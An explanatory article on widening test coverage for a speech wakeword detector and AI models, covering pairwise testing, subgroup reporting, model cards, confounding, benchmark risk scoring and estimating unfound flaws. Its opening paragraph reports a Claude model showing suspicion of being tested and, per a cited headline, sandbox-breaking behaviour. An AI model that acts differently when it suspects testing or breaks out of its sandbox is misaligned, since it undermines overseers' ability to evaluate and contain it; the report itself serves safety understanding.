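Anthropic still considers the risk low, and it gave Claude Mythos 5.2 the same rating in November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the new model's output than in that of other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

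## How can test coverage be widened?

Suppose a company wants to test a new wakeword detector before selling it. It would start by listing the users and conditions that matter, and the ways the device could fail. If it chooses two sexes, five age bands, ten accents, four noise levels and three distances, it has

2 × 5 × 10 × 4 × 3 = 1,200

combinations to test. For each one, it would want to know how often the device misses the wakeword and how often it misses it twice in a row. False accepts need a separate list of sounds, such as news, dinner conversation and text read aloud.

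Complaints about earlier products are a good source for such lists. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, also advise people who build speech datasets to ask sociologists and phoneticians (specialists in speech sounds) which groups to include. The five headings above leave out speech impairments, which produced the largest gap in any of the wakeword studies, so the company would have to recruit people with impairments separately.

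### Testing every pair

Testing all 1,200 combinations would be expensive. In pairwise testing, the company picks a smaller set in which every pair of values occurs at least once. One test with a Scottish woman over 65, speaking from 3 metres away with the television on, covers ten pairs, including "Scottish and over 65" and "television and 3 metres". Each of the ten accents has to occur with each of the five age bands, so the company needs at least 50 combinations. Fifty well-chosen combinations can cover all the other pairs too.

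NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* describes an ordinary software program that has to run on 72 combinations of operating system, browser, processor and other components. Ten tests are enough to cover every pair of options. This works because most software failures depend on only one or two settings. In a NASA database system, a single setting was enough to trigger 67% of the failures. Pairs brought the total to 93%, and sets of three brought it to 98%. NIST warns that in other systems, pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more. To cover every set of three values, the wakeword company would need at least 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 combinations.

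A program with a bug usually fails every time it gets the same settings, but a wakeword detector may miss one Scottish woman and respond to the next. Testing each pair of attributes once, such as Scottish and female, therefore doesn't measure how often the detector misses speakers with both.

The company can test more combinations with each volunteer by changing the noise and distance during the session. Fifty people, one for each pairing of accent and age, could all speak in each of the 12 combinations of noise and distance. That would cover 600 of the 1,200 combinations and probably reveal any severe failure, but each accent would have only five speakers. Herron and colleagues estimate that detecting a 10-point gap in word error rate takes about 35 speakers per group. If miss rates vary as much from person to person as word error rates do, detecting a gap that size across ten accents would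 take about 350 people.

Pairwise testing may also be less efficient for AI models than for ordinary software. Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, studied models that answer questions about images. They altered each image in 20 ways, such as blurring it, and each question in 20 ways, such as adding typing errors, then tried all 400 combinations. Of the questions that the two Qwen models answered correctly after each alteration alone, 26% to 29% failed under at least one combination. Fewer than 0.6% of the individual answers were wrong, so an average would have hidden the problem.

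Wan and Wang had tried every combination, so they could calculate how many of these vulnerable questions a tester would find by trying only 25 per question.

| How the tester picks 25 combinations | Found, Qwen2.5-VL | Found, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest alterations first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations on which other models failed most | 80% | 80% |

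The last method requires full results for other models, which took at least 327,000 queries in this study. A company that has tested several versions of its detector would already have some of this information. It could use a pairwise set as the minimum and add the combinations that caused problems in earlier versions.

Testing only the hardest conditions isn't enough either. Of the questions a Qwen model passed under all 25 combinations of the strongest alterations, 11% to 14% failed under some other combination. A detector that works at 3 metres in loud noise should therefore also be tested at 1 metre in moderate noise.

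### Recording who is speaking

The company can only compare groups if it knows which group each speaker belongs to. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) recommend asking people which group they belong to, or else clearly marking the label as somebody's perception. Crowd workers labelled Speech Commands by ear, so their labels are perceptions.

Sonos shows how a company can do this with consent. Speakers chose their own labels, and the firm Sonos hired collected no personal information beyond the characteristics in the dataset. The speakers agreed to let Sonos share their recordings for non-commercial research, and they earned $15 to $40 an hour. Parents helped their children record.

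Many older collections can't support such comparisons. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) cites a 2020 survey of 66 open speech collections in which more than a third had no information on speakers' gender.

Sometimes a company can't collect the labels. Herron and colleagues note that some countries forbid the analysis of ethnic minorities, and cite a French law from 1978. A company may also decide not to ask its customers for them. The simplest alternative is to recruit a separate panel of volunteers who agree to be labelled.

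A company can also group recordings by things it can measure, such as background noise, pauses and speaking rate. *Houston we have a Divergence* (2024) did this with recordings from NASA's Apollo missions. If a detector fails on slow speech with long pauses, its developers have a reason to test it with people who have dysarthria, even if none of the recordings are labeled for it.

Another option is to train a second model to predict when the first is likely to be wrong. Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Leveraging confidence models for identifying challenging data subgroups in speech models* to find difficult groups without needing demographic data from users. It won't catch mistakes that the second model fails to predict, which an unfamiliar accent could cause.

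### Reporting results by group

Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page "model card" with each model. The card covers the model's purpose, how the developer tested it, and how well it worked for different groups (including combinations such as older women), equipment and surroundings. A card for a wakeword detector would give the decision threshold, the false rejects at that threshold for each age band and accent, and the false accepts per hour for each type of background sound. It should also give the number of speakers in each group so readers can judge how reliable the results are.

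The idea came partly from medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration has required drug companies to break down trial results by age, race and gender since 1998.

Model cards are now common, but many lack the results broken down by group that were their main purpose. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as of October 2022. Only 15.4% had an evaluation section, and the results tended to be averages over the whole test set. Among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 47% had an evaluation section.

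More recent cards mention bias more often. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that about 60% of 100 cards on the same site covered bias and fairness, though often superficially. The two studies used different samples and criteria, so they don't establish how much reporting has improved.

The largest developers do little better. Reuel and colleagues' scale measures, from 0 to 3, how much detail release reports give about differences in performance between groups, with 1 meaning a vague mention. Cohere's reports averaged 2.0, Google's 1.33, OpenAI's 1.18 and Anthropic's 0.67. The average for all developers stayed at or below 1.0 in every quarter from the start of 2023 to September 2025.

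Across all the social impacts they studied, Reuel and colleagues gave developers' reports an average score of 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. This comparison favors outside evaluations because the researchers found them by searching for papers on each topic, so a paper usually entered the sample because it had tested that topic, while a developer's report was included whatever it covered. But the interviews suggest that developers do lack interest in this testing. One interviewee said developers often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business figures or are required by regulation. They also described bias as "something we downplay" in the current political climate.

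Good model cards may benefit developers somewhat. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, and the models' weekly downloads then rose moderately compared with those of similar models. The 40 minutes didn't include testing the models, which is most of the work behind a good card.

Test reports for language models need extra detail because the models' answers vary with the wording of a question and with chance. *Position* (2026), a paper about fairness tests for generative models, proposes "Fairness Cards" that also list the families of prompts, how much results vary between runs, how often the model refuses to answer, and the date of the test.

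### Separating accent from age and sex

A difference between two groups can have a hidden cause. In an invented test, a voice assistant understands 90% of requests from native speakers and 75% from non-native speakers, regardless of sex. If 20% of the men and 40% of the women are non-native speakers, it will understand

men: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 75% = 87%
women: 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 75% = 84%

A simple comparison would suggest that the assistant works worse for women, although the whole gap comes from accent.

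The Sonos dataset allows researchers to check for this. Two sexes, five age bands and eight dialect groups make 80 combinations, and the company set a minimum number of speakers for each. A researcher can therefore compare men and women within the same dialect group. Sekkat and colleagues did this for all groups at once with logistic regression:

ln[ p / (1 − p) ] = b₀ + b(dialect) + b(sex)

Here p is the probability that the system understands a request exactly, and each b measures how much a characteristic raises or lowers the odds. The researchers fitted the formula with and without the dialect term. Without it, the odds were 1.05 times as high for men as for women, a small but statistically significant difference. With it, the difference was no longer significant (p-value 0.8). The system understood speakers from Asia least well, and women made up 62% of that group in the test set. Sekkat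 and colleagues concluded that the apparent sex gap was due to dialect.

Dialect and age remained important after the same check, but part of the gap between dialect groups came from age. Adding age to the formula reduced the odds for Mid-Atlantic speakers from 3.12 to 2.91 times those for speakers from Asia. Younger speakers did better than older ones among people from Asia and Latin America, but worse among native speakers. A formula that adds an age effect to a dialect effect can't represent this reversal, so researchers also need to look directly at combinations of age and dialect.

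Herron and colleagues criticise Sekkat's team for treating each recording as independent, and recommend averaging by speaker before comparing groups. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) used speaker averages on the Sonos data with different models, and again found similar error rates for men and women.

Adjustment works only for characteristics included in the data. Sonos had ethnicity data for only 98 speakers, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between dialect groups among the other speakers comes from ethnicity. The recordings are also all music requests, read aloud close to the microphone in quiet conditions. A wakeword company could use the same design, but it would need new recordings made in noisy conditions and farther from the microphone.

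### Searching for failing groups automatically

A developer may not think to check older women speaking from across a room. DivExplorer is a tool that checks every combination of the recorded attributes, as long as enough recordings match it. Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis (2021), in *Looking for Trouble*, describe how it ranks groups by what they call divergence. For missed wakewords, this would be

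divergence = miss rate in the group − miss rate overall

The minimum group size makes the search manageable. If a dataset has too few recordings of older women, it also has too few of older women with a Scottish accent, so the software can skip every subgroup of older women. Data-mining programs already used this shortcut to find products that shoppers often buy together.

The wakeword company's five attributes define 3,959 possible groups, from "women" to a combination of all five. If the recordings are spread evenly and a group must contain at least 2% of them, 329 groups qualify. These include every combination of two attributes but no combination of sex, age and accent, each of which makes up only 1% of the recordings. A lower minimum would include those groups, but their results would be less reliable.

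The tool also estimates how much each attribute contributes to a group's gap, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Suppose the miss rate is 1 point above average for older people and 2 points above average at 3 metres, but 7 points above average for older people at 3 metres. Adding age first raises the rate by 1 point, and adding it after distance raises the rate by 5, so age's share is the average, 3 points. Distance gets the remaining 4.

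Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues (2024) used the same approach on speech models in *Towards Comprehensive Subgroup Performance Analysis in Speech Models*, and found that models with similar overall results could differ significantly on particular groups. *Divisi* (2025) describes an interactive tool for this kind of search. In safety tests of language models, the tool identified requests for people's addresses as a group with mixed results.

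Other methods don't need a list of attributes. Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues published in 2022, represents each image's content as a list of numbers. It then clusters images that have similar content and on which the model makes similar mistakes, and suggests a description of each cluster. In the researchers' tests, it found 36% of 1,235 known failing groups, which was better than earlier methods. Amazon's team also clustered voices by similarity, but someone still has to listen to the recordings in a cluster to work out what they have in common.

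### Avoiding false alarms

If the detector worked equally well for everyone and each of the 329 comparisons had a 5% chance of a false alarm, an automatic search would still flag about 16 groups on average.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. A group then counts as different only if chance would produce a gap that large less than 0.015% of the time. This prevents most false alarms but also misses many real gaps in small groups.

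The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the share of flagged groups that are false alarms. It sorts the p-values (the probability that chance would produce a gap at least as large) from smallest to largest. With m comparisons and a limit of q, it finds the largest k for which

p(k) ≤ k × q / m

and flags the first k groups. If the wakeword company accepts that 10% of its flagged groups may be false alarms, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.0003 if only one group is flagged, and the tenth smallest below about 0.003 if ten are. The groups overlap, which can weaken the method's guarantee, so the company should still make new recordings of any group it flags.

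A test can also include a comparison that should show no difference. Voices change little in middle age, so a gap in error rates between people in their thirties and forties suggests a problem with the data. Herron and colleagues found such a gap in Fair-speech, a collection of voice commands from 593 people. They also found that the error rate for men was about twice the rate for women. Both gaps disappeared when they compared people who matched on every other recorded characteristic, but the gap between Black and white speakers remained.

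### Testing behaviours and several properties

Wider groups don't help if the test measures only one kind of failure. CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, gave developers of language software a systematic way to write tests for particular behaviours. It has three types of test, which are easy to adapt to a wakeword detector:

| Type of test | What it checks | Wakeword example |
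|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | A simple case works | The device responds to a clear "Alexa" from 1 metre |
| Invariance | A harmless change doesn't alter the answer | It still responds when the same speaker talks slightly faster |
| Directional expectation | A change moves the answer in the expected direction | Its score doesn't drop when the speaker moves closer in a quiet room |

A failed test shows developers a specific behaviour to fix, which an average score can't do. Developers still have to think of which behaviours to test. In AdaTest, a 2022 successor, a language model suggests new test cases and a person chooses which ones to pursue. Wan and Wang's work builds on this approach by testing combinations of changes.

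HELM, a Stanford project from 2022, tested 30 language models on 42 tasks. On the core tasks, it measured accuracy and six other properties where possible, including fairness, robustness and efficiency. Before HELM, the models had been tested on an average of only 17.9% of these core tasks, which made them hard to compare. HELM raised this to 96%.

Stanford has since split HELM into several leaderboards, including HELM Safety for harmful answers and HELM Capabilities for skills. This makes each one easier to update. But someone who reads only the capabilities leaderboard no longer sees fairness next to accuracy, and showing the two together was one of the best features of the original.

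### Checking the benchmark itself

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) introduced BenchRisk, which scores benchmarks on how well they guard against misleading their users. The researchers read the documentation of 26 language model benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark can mislead people and 196 measures that reduce the risk.

BenchRisk gives each problem a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood that starts at 1. For example, developers can tune a model to a benchmark if they can run it as often as they like. This problem has a severity of 0.8. Limiting the runs cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the benchmark earns the difference of 0.56 points. BenchRisk adds up the points in five areas and converts them to a scale from 0 to 100.

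| Benchmark | Lasting value | Coverage of its subject | Average of all five areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate (safety) | 75 | 51 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI, private version (puzzles) | 52 | 44 | 61 |
| ARC-AGI, public version | 9 | 44 | 49 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0 | 51 | 49 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11 | 52 | 40 |

Sixteen of the 26 benchmarks did nothing to address the basic problem of a task being too broad for any test to cover reasonably well. Developers can avoid this problem by narrowing what a benchmark claims to measure. For example, MLPerf Tiny's streaming test covers very little, but it would mislead few buyers if it were named as a test of one word in digital audio.

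BenchRisk scores depend heavily on judgement. When five of the researchers separately scored BBQ, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 measures. McGregor and colleagues also plan to accept what benchmark developers say about their own practices without asking for evidence. The highest-scoring benchmark, AILuminate, comes from MLCommons, and one of its contributors also worked on BenchRisk. A low score is still a useful warning, but the list of 57 problems may help test designers more than the score does.

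### Estimating what remains unfound

A company can estimate how many flaws it has missed by asking two testers to work separately and comparing their lists. Suppose one finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with 5 on both lists. The second tester found 5 of the first tester's 20, or a quarter. If that tester finds about a quarter of all flaws, then 15 is a quarter of the total:

20 × 15 / 5 = 60

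If one group of testers finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with 5 in common, together they have found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different flaws. The overlap suggests a total of about 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60, so about 30 remain. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.

With only five flaws in common, the estimate is very rough. A standard correction for small numbers, (21 × 16) / 6 − 1, gives 55 flaws in total. The usual margin of error is about 28, so there could be almost no flaws left to find or more than 50.

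The method also assumes that the testers work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, both testers tend to find the obvious ones. Suppose a detector has 30 easy flaws and 60 hard ones. One tester finds 18 easy flaws and 3 hard ones, and the other finds 15 easy and 3 hard. If the only flaws they both find are 9 easy ones, the estimate is 21 × 18 / 9 = 42, although the true total is 90.

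If the testers split up the work, the estimate will be too high instead, because one who tests only accents and one who tests only noise will find few of the same flaws. If they find none in common, the formula divides by zero.

The testers also have to agree on what counts as one flaw. "Misses Scottish speakers" and "misses Scottish women over 65" could be one flaw or two, and the choice changes the estimate. If neither tester can recruit children, the estimate leaves out any flaw that affects only children. So a high estimate is a good reason to keep testing, but a low one doesn't show that a product is ready to sell.

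### What wider testing costs

Paying speakers to test a wakeword is fairly cheap. If each person says it 20 times in 12 conditions, at ten seconds per attempt, a session takes 40 minutes. At $40 an hour, the top rate paid to Sonos's speakers, hiring 50 people for an hour each would cost $2,000, and hiring 350 would cost $14,000. Finding the right people, renting rooms and paying staff would probably cost more than the speakers' pay.

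Privacy is a harder problem because a voice can identify its owner. In the plan with 50 speakers, each combination of accent and age has only one speaker, so publishing a result for "Scottish, over 65" would reveal how well the device understood that person. The company could publish results for each accent and each age band separately, but that would hide the combinations it set out to test. Mitchell and colleagues suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures. The noise protects individuals but makes results for small groups even less certain.

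Developers can also tune their products to new tests. If a benchmark uses four published noise recordings, developers can train a detector to handle only those four. Keeping some recordings secret helps, which is why the private version of ARC-AGI is rated far higher than the public one for lasting value. A wakeword benchmark could publish half of its recordings so that outsiders can check its results, and keep the other half secret for official scores, replacing the secret half from time to time.

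### Do these methods find flaws before release?

The best evidence on widening test coverage comes from people testing software. In a comparison across ten software projects, testers who used pairwise selection found 2.4 times as many defects per hour as testers who chose cases by hand, and 13% more defects in total. Ribeiro's team found that developers with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it. A Microsoft team also used CheckList to find new bugs in a commercial product that the company had already tested extensively. People using AdaTest were five to ten times as effective at finding bugs as people using earlier methods, but AdaTest's inventors ran that comparison themselves.

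The evidence for the search tools is weaker. Researchers have mostly shown that tools like Domino can recover failures they already knew about, or find gaps in models already public. Wan and Wang also tested released models. HELM and model cards help people compare systems and interpret results, but a card can't reveal a failure that nobody tested for.

No published study appears to compare these methods on a wakeword detector before release. A company could run one cheaply by giving two teams the same unfinished detector and the same budget. One team would use its normal tests, and the other would use a pairwise test plan and break down its results by group. The company could then compare how many serious failures each team found that later turned up in customers' homes.
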